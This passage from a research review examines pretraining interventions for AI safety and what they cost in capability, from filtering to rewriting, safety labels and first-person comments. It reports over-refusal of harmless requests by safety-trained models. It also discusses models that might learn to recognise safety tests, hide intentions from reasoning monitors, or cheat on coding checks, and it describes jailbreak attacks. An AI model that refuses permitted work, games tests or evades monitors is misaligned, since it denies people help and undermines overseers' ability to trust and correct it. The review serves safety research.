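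A constant slowdown would also offer less protection as compute grows. With a 7,000-fold slowdown, a filtered model trained with $10^{26}$ operations would have as much medical knowledge as an unfiltered compute-optimal model of about 11 billion parameters. With a 30-fold slowdown, it would match one of about 170 billion. To keep a frontier model's knowledge of the filtered subject at the level of a very small model's, the slowdown would have to grow almost as fast as compute does. The largest model that Rathi and Radford trained used about 1/800 of the compute of GPT-3, so their data can't show whether the slowdown would grow that fast.

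The trend could reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. They mention GPT-2, which learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English web pages. Shilov and colleagues point to research on data poisoning, in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If dangerous knowledge works the same way, larger models will need more accurate filters. The comparison may be too pessimistic, though, because planting a specific behaviour is probably easier than teaching a whole field.

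A model might also infer what the filter removed. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models can combine facts from separate training documents to reach conclusions found in none of them, and they consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can arise this way from filtered text. Medicine is a weak test of this because it contains many arbitrary facts, such as drug names and doses, that a model could not infer by reasoning. Hacking would be a stronger test because it depends more on skill than on facts.

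O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can also use knowledge supplied in the prompt. A filtered model with a search tool might therefore need only a few examples to regain a removed skill. Rathi and Radford say filtering would still help somewhat, because a model that has to reason through an unfamiliar subject produces more text in which monitoring systems can spot misuse.

Filtering may also harm performance on other subjects more as scale increases. Compute-optimal experiments use each document once, on the assumption that more text is always available to replace what the filter removes, but frontier developers may run short of good text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that when data is limited and compute is plentiful, a language model can perform best with no filter. That result concerns quality filters, but a safety filter also discards text that a large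 model could have learned from, which gives developers a reason to consider rewriting harmful passages instead.

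## Rewriting and annotating harmful text

Instead of deleting a harmful passage, developers can rewrite it with context and warnings, turn it into a conversation in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, or keep it and label it as harmful. Newer methods insert short comments that judge the text the model has just read. In the studies that give figures, these methods changed average benchmark scores by about a point or less. The larger drawback is the extra work needed to prepare the data and, for one method, to generate answers.

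### Marking text as good or bad

An early version of annotation comes from Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models of about 100 million parameters to avoid toxic language, personal information or badly formatted Python code. Their most successful method, conditional training, has three steps:

1. An automatic scorer rates every sentence or line of the training text.
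2. A special "good" token goes in front of each segment that scores above a threshold, and a "bad" token goes in front of the rest.
3. After training on all of the text, the model receives the "good" token at the start of each answer, which steers it towards text of that kind.

In conditional training, the model still learns from the bad segments, but it also learns to distinguish them from the rest of the text. Korbak and colleagues found that this method reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten, even when the prompts were designed to provoke it.

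They measured capability with Lambada, HumanEval and GLUE, a set of language tasks for which each model gets extra training. They also measured how closely the models' predictions matched GPT-3's on text that GPT-3 had written. The models maintained their performance on the downstream tasks but did worse on the comparison with GPT-3. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), suggests this is because GPT-3's text contains no special tokens, so it is unfamiliar to a model that has always seen them. If so, some of the penalty came from the test and not from lost ability. Any method that inserts markers into the training text could have this problem.

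### Rewriting, refusals and moral lessons

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined several of these ideas in a 1.7-billion-parameter model called SafeLM. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and treated them according to their scores:

- **Scores 1 to 3.** Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, rewrote the text in one of 12 formats, such as a podcast or a classroom lecture. The new version was supposed to keep the facts and explain why the subject is sensitive.
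- **Scores 4 and 5.** A language model turned the text into conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses. Llama then turned these conversations into educational articles about the moral reasons for refusing.
- **Tags.** In the final version, the researchers also inserted a warning tag at random positions in unsafe text, amounting to 5% of its length.

The tag enables a generation method called SafeBeam. The model keeps several partial answers at once and estimates how likely the warning tag is to follow each possible next word. It discards the riskiest half of the candidates and continues with the most probable of the rest.

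Before post-training, the standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model completed 11%. The researchers then post-trained both models on data that included examples of refusals, and the paper describes all attack success rates after this step as near zero. The difference reappeared when they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of harmless math problems. The standard model's attack success rate nearly quadrupled to 38.8%, which implies that it was about 10% before fine-tuning, not quite "near zero".

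The table shows how the rate after this fine-tuning changed as the researchers added each intervention. All figures are percentages, and the average covers nine benchmarks.

| Pretraining data | Attack success | Benchmark average | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.8 | 42.8 | 35.2 | 7.0 |
| Only text with score 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 | 34.6 | 5.7 |
| + rewritten text | 33.6 | 43.5 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
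| + refusals | 25.1 | – | – | – |
| + moral lessons | 20.0 | 42.9 | 33.3 | 4.7 |
| + tags and SafeBeam | 8.4 | – | – | – |

The paper's main claim is that attack success fell from 38.8% to 8.4% without loss of performance. But its benchmark table omits the tagged model, so the evidence of unchanged performance comes from the model with a 20.0% attack success rate. The 8.4% also depends on SafeBeam, which the standard model could not use. Training with the tags earlier does matter, since the rate was about 30% when the researchers introduced them only during fine-tuning.

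Results also differ between benchmarks in ways the average doesn't show. On TriviaQA, a factual test with about 18,000 questions, accuracy fell from 35.2% to 33.3%. That is nearly four times the standard error for a gap between two models at this accuracy, which is about 0.5 points. Adding the rewritten text even lowered the score compared with leaving the unsafe text out, although rewriting was meant to preserve facts. With one result per recipe, this could be chance variation between training runs or a real weakness of rewriting. In the paper's example, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation between a parent and a child. The part of the conversation that the paper prints mentions neither Duluth nor 1920.

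Several other benchmarks could not have revealed a loss because the models scored at or near chance. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so guessing would yield 20%, and all four models scored between 18.8% and 20.9%. MMLU scores were only two to four points above chance.

### Starting the interventions later

Maini and colleagues applied their changes from the start of training. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same interventions and model size but varied the starting point. Their models trained only on safe text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of a 600-billion-token run, and on the modified data for the rest. The 100% model's data therefore contained no rewritten text, refusals or tags, but it was still filtered, so the study doesn't measure capability loss relative to ordinary pretraining.

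The table shows benchmark scores in percent. The last column is recalculated from the individual scores.

| Interventions start after | Average of seven | TriviaQA | CommonsenseQA | Average without TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2 | 12.7 | 19.7 | 41.3 |
| 20% | 36.7 | 10.0 | 22.9 | 41.2 |
| 60% | 35.6 | 5.8 | 21.1 | 40.5 |
| 100% | 36.1 | 6.0 | 21.6 | 41.1 |

Sam and colleagues conclude that earlier interventions seem to improve capabilities slightly, but most of the improvement comes from TriviaQA. The 0% model's scores on the seven benchmarks add up to 8.0 points more than the 100% model's, and TriviaQA accounts for 6.7 of those points. Without it, the two models' averages differ by only 0.2 points. CommonsenseQA scores are again close to chance, so they add mostly noise.

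The TriviaQA gap is far too large to come from the choice of questions, but it may not reflect knowledge of facts. Sam and colleagues gave the models no solved examples on this benchmark. Maini and colleagues' models, which were the same size and trained on similar data, scored 33% to 35%, so the two studies probably ran the test differently. The refusal conversations may have taught the early-start models to answer questions directly, which helps most when there are no examples to copy. A test with solved examples would show whether the early-start models knew more facts. Without one, the gap is weak evidence for a negative tax.

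The best time to start the interventions for safety depended on how the models generated their answers. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% of training produced the safest models, both before and after post-training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% was best. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was best in these tests, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the warning tag means. But against attacks that add an optimised string of characters to the request, SafeBeam worked better when the interventions started at 20% or 60%.

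An earlier start also means more modified data, as in Tice and colleagues' experiment. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of modified data, so the amount alone can't explain the results. Random differences between training runs might explain some of the results. The error bands on the attack results don't capture those differences, because the five seeds are repeated samples of answers from the same models. Each pretraining run took six to seven days on 32 H100 chips, or roughly 5,000 chip-hours.

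### Refusing harmless requests

A model trained on many refusals might also refuse harmless requests. Sam and colleagues tested this with harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. With ordinary sampling, the models that started the interventions at 0% or 20% complied slightly more often than the later ones. With SafeBeam, the early-start models refused somewhat more often, but a larger share of the answers they gave were helpful.

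Maini and colleagues likewise found no increase in over-refusal on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, although their introduction mentions "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal". But in outside tests, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Safe Data* that SafeLM complied with 88.7% of Alpaca requests, compared with 93.7% for their own standard model. SafeLM refused requests for a Shakespearean-style itinerary for Japan and for a diaper advertisement. On the instruction-following test IFEval, it scored 13% and the standard model scored 27%.

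Most of this problem probably comes from post-training. Minder and colleagues found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts, about twice the rate of their own models. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, the rate fell to 17.3%, in line with the others, but attacks succeeded more often. The low IFEval score may have a similar cause, since Li and colleagues post-trained their standard model on different data.

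### Regular safety labels

Rewriting does not remove the risk that a model will combine harmless facts into harmful answers. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with invented drugs and symptoms. Their training text can state that a drug causes heart failure, which is a useful warning about side effects. A statement that starts from heart failure and names a drug that would cause it counts as harmful because it answers a would-be poisoner's question.

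They trained 135-million-parameter models on about 2.5 billion tokens of such text. One model's data had none of the harmful statements, but an attacker who supplied the first word of the answer could still get the harmful information 31% of the time. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings raised the rate to 43%, presumably because the warnings still named the drug. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome nearly eliminated the problem but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

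This seems to contradict Maini and colleagues, whose model was safer with rewritten text than with safe text alone, but the two experiments test different things. Rewriting can make a model less willing to help with something harmful, but it is a poor way to keep the model from knowing how to do it. Sam and colleagues accept that their methods would probably need additions to deal with biological weapons or hacking.

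Li and colleagues' alternative is to train the model to check its own text as it writes. They call it Safety Reflection Pretraining:

1. Split each document into segments of up to 100 words, without breaking up sentences where possible.
2. Have a small safety classifier, with 0.6 billion parameters, judge each segment.
3. Insert the verdict after the segment, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. After an unsafe verdict, insert the token that ends a text, so that the model learns to stop there.
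4. Add the same kind of verdicts to the example answers used in post-training.

The main experiment used 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The attacks either supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer or added an optimised string of characters to the request. The table shows how often the models complied, according to where safety labels appeared in the training data. Even the model without labels had ordinary refusal training.

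| Labels in pretraining | Labels in post-training | Supplied opening | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Using labels only in post-training produced about four fifths of the improvement against supplied openings. Using them only in pretraining did not help against that attack and made the model more vulnerable to the other. But adding pretraining labels to post-training labels cut the remaining failures by more than half. The model with both also caught 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for the model with labels only in post-training, but it raised slightly more false alarms.

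The model with labels in both stages averaged 46.8% on six general benchmarks, compared with 47.6% for the standard model. Question sampling alone could easily produce this 0.8-point gap. The model with labels scored slightly higher on IFEval (28.1% against 27.4%) and complied with more harmless requests (96.0% against 93.7%).

Li and colleagues also trained models of 135 million, 360 million and 4 billion parameters. Using labels in both stages gave the lowest attack success rate at every size. However, among models with labels only in post-training, larger ones were much better at recognising unsafe text, so pretraining labels may add less in larger models. The researchers suggest labelling only a later part of the corpus to save money. Spacing the labels further apart is a less promising way to save. In 360-million-parameter models trained on 25 billion tokens, 21% of supplied-opening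 attacks succeeded with one label per 100 words, compared with 39% with one per 300 words.

The protection also depends on the developer's control over how the model is fine-tuned and prompted. After the model was fine-tuned on harmful examples, attacks succeeded 7% of the time if the developer had mixed in a few of the original post-training examples and prompted the model to begin its answer with a safety label. Without these measures, attacks succeeded 79.5% of the time, so the labels offer little protection for a model whose weights anyone can download.

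### Comments in the assistant's voice

Minder and colleagues' Synthetic Persona Pretraining adds first-person comments that draw on a constitution of 35 articles, rather than only giving a verdict on the text. The same values then appear in the post-training answers. The researchers annotated every document that Maini and colleagues' classifier rated 3 or higher, plus an equal amount of harmless text, about 10% of documents in total. Comments average 53 tokens and appear at a random point in the document. The model cannot attend to the comment when it predicts the rest of the document, so the insertion shouldn't interfere with learning the original text.

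The comparison was unusually well controlled. At each of two scales, the researchers trained an untreated model, a filtered model and three models with comments added at different stages, and gave them all the same post-training. In the 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens, adding comments throughout pretraining raised the share of correct answers about the constitution from 55.2% to 66.7% (guessing would yield 25%). It also lowered the rate of misaligned choices in moral dilemmas by 18 percentage points. Filtering out harmful documents brought no such improvement in the dilemmas.

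As with Li and colleagues' labels, the benefit depended on matching post-training. Just before post-training, the gap in the moral dilemmas was only 2.8 points. In smaller models, replacing the original comments with third-person comments or plain summaries removed most of the gain on constitution questions, so extra synthetic text alone was not enough.

The smaller models had 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. At that scale, the comments reduced misaligned choices by 2 points, compared with 18 at the larger scale. The improvement on the harder constitution questions grew from about 6 to 18 points with scale, while the improvement in resistance to attacks stayed about the same. Since the larger models had both more parameters and more data, and each recipe had one run, these results cannot establish whether the added parameters or the added data caused the differences.

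At both scales, models trained with and without the comments had broadly similar general benchmark scores and refused harmless requests about as often. The exception was the small capability drop in the larger models that had comments in the final stage.

### What the methods cost

The table compares the methods' other drawbacks. The compute percentages are estimates based on the number of operations needed for training, reading and writing at the model sizes in each study. The estimates for Maini and colleagues assume 600 billion training tokens and rewritten passages about as long as the originals.

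| Method | Text added or replaced | Preparing the data | Generating answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad tokens (Korbak and colleagues) | One token per sentence or line | Scoring every segment | One extra token |
| Rewriting (Maini and colleagues) | Over 100 billion tokens | About 50% of training compute, plus scoring | No extra cost |
| Refusals and moral lessons (Maini and colleagues) | About 2% of the corpus each | About 6% of training compute each, plus scoring | No extra cost |
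| Tags with SafeBeam (Maini and colleagues) | 5% of unsafe text | Scoring only | At least 20 times the compute |
| Safety labels (Li and colleagues) | About 2% | About 12% of training compute | Answers about 2% longer |
| First-person comments (Minder and colleagues) | 0.55% | About twice the chip-hours of training | No extra cost |

The 2% figure for refusals assumes that harmful text is as common as it is in Minder and colleagues' corpus, where the classifier gave 2% of documents a score of 4 or 5.

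Scoring can take more compute than rewriting. Maini and colleagues combined a small classifier with a 7-billion-parameter language model and used the higher of the two scores. Reading a token with that language model takes about 1.4 times as much compute as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on it, so scoring the whole corpus this way would take more compute than the training run. Scoring also doesn't guarantee accurate labels. Minder and colleagues used only a small classifier from the same project. When they checked 975 documents with its highest score, a stronger model classified fewer than 3% as severely harmful and 61% as harmless. The false alarms included spam, source code and safety data sheets. A false alarm matters little if the document only gains a comment, but rewriting a harmless document wastes compute and may lose information.

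Minder and colleagues' figures also show that an operation count can greatly understate the chip time required. Reading the 51 million documents and writing the comments should have taken about 4% as much compute as training the 3-billion-parameter model. In practice, generation took about 13,000 chip-hours, compared with 6,300 for the training run. The generator used only 5% to 15% of the chips' capacity, while training used about 40%. The generator also had to process long instructions with every document.

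As with filtering, preparing the data takes a smaller share of compute for larger models. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on Minder and colleagues' corpus would take roughly 150,000 chip-hours, so the compute for the comments would fall to about 9% of that for training. SafeBeam's relative overhead does not shrink with model size. Sam and colleagues ran it with 10 partial answers at a time. Since it discards half the candidates at each step, it has to evaluate at least 20 to keep 10, whereas ordinary sampling evaluates one. It would need this extra computation for every token of every answer, however large the model.

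## Losses that standard benchmarks miss

Most studies so far measure capability by averaging scores on common benchmarks. That average can stay flat while a model loses an ability that few of the questions test. Filtering out toxic training text, for instance, has made models worse at recognising toxicity and at predicting text by and about minorities. It may also make toxic language harder to remove later. Researchers suspect that changing the text about AI in a model's training data has hidden drawbacks too, but have barely measured them.

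### How an average hides a loss

If a share $q$ of the test questions depends on some ability, and accuracy on those questions falls by $d$ points, the overall score falls by only $q \times d$ points. MMLU covers 57 subjects, averaging about 246 questions each. Suppose a filter removes everything a model knows about one subject of average size, so that accuracy on it drops from 45% to the 25% expected from guessing. The MMLU score then falls by 20/57, or 0.35 points, and an average of seven benchmarks that includes MMLU falls by 0.05 points. Nobody would notice the loss, because two equally good models could easily differ by a full point on MMLU by chance.

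The tester could detect the loss from the same answers by scoring that subject separately. With 246 questions, the standard error of the gap is about 4.2 points, so a 20-point drop is nearly five standard errors. The tester has to choose the subject in advance, because about three of the 57 subjects would show a statistically significant gap by chance alone.

Separate scoring doesn't help if the untreated model scores near chance on the subject, as small models often do. If a model starts at 28% accuracy, losing all knowledge of the subject would lower its accuracy by 3 points, which is less than one standard error.

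Gains on some questions can also mask losses on others. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on web text after removing documents that a classifier rated as low-quality. The strictest filter discarded more than half the corpus and still raised average question-answering performance by 0.7%. But performance on questions about books fell by 6.7%, even though the classifier favoured text resembling Wikipedia and books.

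Some losses don't affect the average benchmark score because none of the benchmarks test for them. A model can become more likely to refuse harmless requests, as some of Sam and colleagues' early-start models did, and still score well on MMLU.

### Recognising toxic language

Websites use language models to find abusive messages, and a model that recognises abuse poorly may also be worse at avoiding it. Longpre and colleagues tested whether removing toxic text from pretraining makes models worse at recognising abuse. They scored every document with Perspective, a commercial toxicity classifier whose scores run from 0 to 1, and removed documents that scored above various thresholds. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents. They then fine-tuned each model on several datasets to detect offensive language. Two of these datasets came from DynaHate, a collection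 of examples that people wrote to fool classifiers.

The table shows test scores in percent. The unfiltered model appears twice because the paper reports separate baseline scores for its toxicity and quality experiments.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (toxicity experiment) | 100 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 |
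| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 |
| Least toxic | 92 | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| None (quality experiment) | 100 | 93.1 | 91.0 | 87.4 | 83.5 |
| Low quality | 46 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 89.9 | 86.6 |

The strictest toxicity filter lowered the score by 8.6 points on the last DynaHate test but by only 0.9 on ToxiGen. Someone who used only ToxiGen would have concluded that filtering did almost no harm. Having less training text probably didn't cause the loss, since the quality filter removed even more text and scores rose slightly. The strictest toxicity filter did cut the paper's measure of toxic output by about half.

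Longpre and colleagues recommend the inverse filter to developers who want a model that detects toxicity well. The evidence for this is limited, because each recipe had only one pretraining run and the two baseline scores on Social Bias Frames differ by 1.9 points, almost as much as the inverse filter's apparent gain of 2.0.

Toxicity filtering also lowered average question-answering performance, by 2.7% at the strictest setting, but the researchers suspected that the smaller corpus caused this loss. A later small-corpus experiment in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) supports that explanation. Dropping the 3.4% of sentences that were toxic or hateful slightly harmed performance, and so did dropping the same number of harmless sentences, but only dropping the toxic ones greatly reduced the model's social bias. A developer with plenty of replacement text might therefore avoid the general loss,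 but more harmless text would not necessarily restore the model's ability to recognise toxicity.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, separated the two effects by adding toxic text instead of removing it. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who inserted safety labels.) They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from the anonymous forum 4chan. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25%, which raised the total from 20 to 26 billion tokens, and used two seeds for each mixture. As the 4chan share rose, the models steadily improved at judging whether text was toxic. Their average over eight common benchmarks stayed between 51% and 52%, so it did not reflect this improvement.

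### Text by and about minorities

Toxicity filters also remove harmless text, and they remove more of it for some groups than for others. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on models by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on filtered web text. They removed documents with Perspective toxicity scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% or 22% of the corpus, respectively.

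The mildest filter raised the loss by 0.03 nats on the least toxic documents and by 0.54 nats on the most toxic. Since only about 0.6% of documents were that toxic, the larger increase would add roughly 0.003 nats to an average over the whole corpus. The strictest filter raised the losses by 0.17 and 0.90 nats, and the model's overall loss was about the same as an unfiltered model's at less than a third of the size.

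Filtering raised the loss unevenly on harmless text, as well as on abusive text, where a higher loss may be acceptable or even the aim. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412 nats, but the filtered model did worse on the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. It also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English, the researchers' term for the dialect more typical of white Americans. African-American English made up only 0.07% of the corpus before filtering, and the unfiltered model already predicted it much worse, at 5.53 nats compared with 4.77 for white-aligned English.

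Human raters judged how grammatical, comprehensible and relevant the models' text was, and filtering changed their ratings by at most 4%.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern with methods applied to a finished GPT-2 model. One method, which steers the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". These are loss increases of 0.74 and 1.46 nats.

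These experiments help explain why a pretraining filter would do harm, but they can't show how much, because they did not change the pretraining data. The detoxification methods relied on comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments mention the minorities they attack. A classifier trained on such labels learns to treat the dialect and the names of minority groups as signs of toxicity. Welbl and colleagues saw this effect in their most strictly filtered model, where 30% of the output that Perspective still rated as toxic contained the word "gay". Human raters also found that most of the text with the highest toxicity scores from heavily detoxified models was not toxic.

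More recent work shows that filters still remove text about some groups more often than others, though the pattern depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web pages that mention people by name. A widely used list of sexual terms removed 4.2% of the sentences that named Western women and 2.3% of those that named Western men. Perspective removed about 0.1% for every group. Two quality filters removed sentences about men more often than sentences about women, and the stricter one removed 45% of those about Western men and 33% of those about Western women.

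A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), found that the same word list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These rates are high because they cover only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Two linguistics students reviewed a sample of the flagged sentences and would have kept 88.5% of them. That figure may overstate the error rate, since the sample deliberately included many cases on which the automated systems disagreed.

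Neither study trained a model on the filtered text, so the best evidence of how such filters affect a model's abilities is still from 2021. Classifiers and models have improved since then, and the size of the loss could be quite different today.

### Steering a model away from harm

Filtering can also make later safety training less effective, which no test of the base model's general abilities would reveal. Li, Chen and colleagues applied several methods for reducing toxicity to their models. The models whose training data included 4chan started out more toxic than the model trained only on clean text, but were usually less toxic than it after this treatment.

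The explanation they propose starts from the idea that a language model represents concepts as directions in the space of its internal activity. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length 1. The entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it coincides with one of them. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for a harmless concept, pushing the model away from toxicity also disturbs the harmless concept. More examples of toxic text might make the direction for toxicity more distinct.

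The researchers first tested this on a toy model that had to learn 12 patterns with only four internal dimensions. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, it was more entangled than the rest. As they added examples of that group, its entanglement fell towards the average for the other patterns.

In the 1-billion-parameter models, simple classifiers were trained to detect toxicity from the activity of individual attention heads (small components that pass information between words). Adding 25% 4chan data raised the classifiers' average accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, but it also produced more heads with especially high accuracy. These heads matter because the steering method adjusts only the 30 best. The measurements show that the model represents toxicity more clearly, which fits the proposed explanation, but they do not directly measure how entangled toxicity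 is with other concepts.

The table shows the toxicity of each model's continuations of ToxiGen prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model's loss on ordinary web text, in nats.

| Steering | Toxicity, clean data | Loss, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
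| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The clean model needed strong steering to bring its toxicity below 20, which raised its loss by 0.28 nats. The 4chan model needed only weak steering, which left its loss 0.05 nats above the unsteered clean model's. The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, where reducing toxicity to about 20 raised the clean model's loss by 0.12 nats and again left the 4chan model's loss 0.05 nats above the unsteered clean model's.

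The effect of the 4chan data varied between methods. Preference training lowered ToxiGen toxicity to 38.9 in the clean model and 27.5 in the 4chan model, but after supervised fine-tuning alone the scores were 39.3 and 37.6. Without steering, the 4chan data made no real difference against attacks that add an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. With strong steering, these attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, but the test used only 200 requests, so chance could explain the gap. Toxicity after steering began to rise again when 4chan exceeded 10% of the data.

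Tice and colleagues suggest that something similar could explain one of their odder results, in which a model trained throughout on documents about misaligned AI became less misaligned than the baseline after post-training. But a model trained without ordinary text about AI also ended up less misaligned than the baseline, although this theory might predict that removing such text would be a disadvantage.

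Rathi and Radford provide stronger contrary evidence. They found that removing medical words made it easier to teach a model to refuse health questions. They also trained simple classifiers to distinguish medical from non-medical words using the models' internal activity. The classifiers did only slightly worse with filtered models than with unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew.

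The two findings are compatible if, as Rathi and Radford suggest, a filtered model recognises medical questions by their unfamiliar words, which toxic messages rarely contain. Descriptions of lies and manipulation by an AI system also mostly use ordinary words. Filtering out all such examples may therefore resemble filtering toxicity more than filtering medicine, although nobody has tested this directly.

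### Suspected losses in models trained on altered text about AI

A model trained on little text about AI may know little about AI safety. Tice and colleagues suspect that their filtered model does not know how a deceptive AI system might cause harm, but they did not test this. Their misalignment questions ask what the model would do, and a model can choose the safer action without understanding the danger. This gap would be a serious drawback for a developer who wanted the model to help with safety research or check the work of other AI systems.

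Some gaps in a model's knowledge could be desirable. Tice and colleagues point out that detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model detect when it is being monitored. A developer might want to remove those descriptions but keep general material on AI safety. On a test that covered both subjects, the intended gap would count as a loss.

Adding documents about AI might also teach the model to recognise safety tests and behave well only during them, because the documents often describe the kinds of dilemmas those tests use. OpenAI raises this possibility about its own midtraining experiment and leaves it to future work. If the model does learn this, it could behave worse in real use than its safety scores suggest.

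OpenAI also suggests that making misalignment more prominent in training could make a model harder to monitor. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of deception. A model that has read a lot about AI systems being caught might reveal less of its intentions in that reasoning. OpenAI did not measure this either. It tested capabilities with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and programming problems from CodeForces. Neither would show a change in test awareness or in how openly the model reasons.

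### Targeted tests

The table lists a test for each loss, to run on both a treated and an untreated model. It also shows whether the studies in this section measured that loss after a change to the training text.

| Possible loss | Targeted test | Measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxicity | Classify abusive and harmless text, including examples written to fool classifiers | Yes, up to 1.5 billion parameters |
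| Handling text by and about minorities | Compare loss on matched texts, and have people rate the model's replies | Loss only, at 1.4 billion parameters |
| Being easy to steer away from harm | Apply safety methods at several strengths, and compare the capability lost at equal levels of harm | Yes, at 1 billion parameters |
| Knowledge of AI safety | Ask factual questions about the subject | No |
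| Behaving the same when not tested | Compare behaviour in obvious tests and realistic situations | No |
| Legible reasoning | Count how often a monitor detects known cheating | No |

For toxicity, testers should report each dataset separately and also test the models without fine-tuning. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on thousands of labelled examples, which could have restored some of the ability that filtering removed. A test with only a few solved examples in the prompt would be more sensitive.

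For dialects, the best material is the same message written in two ways, such as the tweets that Xu and colleagues used. If $\Delta L$ is the treated model's loss minus the untreated model's, then the extra harm to African-American English is

$$\Delta L_{\text{African-American}} - \Delta L_{\text{white-aligned}}$$

This removes any general loss of capability, as well as the gap between dialects that existed before filtering. But a small difference in loss doesn't prove that the model treats the dialects equally. Welbl and colleagues illustrate this with a filter on a model's output. Suppose the filter blocks text about women 99 times out of 100. Each such text keeps at least a hundredth of its former probability, so its total loss rises by at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. Over a 100-token text, that is less than 0.05 nats per token, even though the model now hardly ever writes about women.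 Testers therefore also need to examine the model's output.

A test of AI safety knowledge could draw on the textbook that Tice and colleagues used for some of their misalignment questions. It could include questions about what the textbook's terms mean and how the risks it describes arise. A second test on other areas of computing would show whether a filter had removed more than intended.

Test awareness is harder to measure, because asking a model whether it is being tested may suggest the answer. Evaluators can instead write each dilemma in two versions, one that looks like an exam question and one that looks like ordinary work. If added documents make the model safer only in the exam version, they have probably taught it to recognise tests. OpenAI's evaluation already includes some real ChatGPT conversations, for which the model writes a new final reply.

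To measure how legible a model's reasoning is, a tester needs a way to identify misbehavior that doesn't depend on that reasoning. Some of OpenAI's impossible coding tasks demand a running time that no legitimate solution could achieve, so a model that passes the automatic checks must have cheated. The tester could collect these cases, show a monitor only the reasoning, and record how often it detects the cheating. If the monitor misses a larger share of cheating by the treated model than by the untreated one, the added documents have made cheating harder to detect, even if the treated model cheats less often.

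## Claims that filtering and safety data improve capability

Some alignment researchers hope for a negative alignment tax, meaning that alignment improves capabilities instead of slightly reducing them. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, describes the best imaginable case as a technique that eliminates existential risk from AI and improves capabilities so clearly that anyone trying to build human-level AI would have to use it to compete.

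The essay's main example is RLHF. GPT-4 is safer and far more useful than its base model, and every major developer has adopted RLHF, including some that seem to have little interest in safety. The essay also quotes Bai and colleagues' finding that RLHF improved their larger models. It gives OpenAI's o1 as another example, attributing the model's gains in safety and reasoning to rewarding each step of its reasoning. A commenter pointed out that it is unclear from OpenAI's public documentation whether o1 was trained this way.

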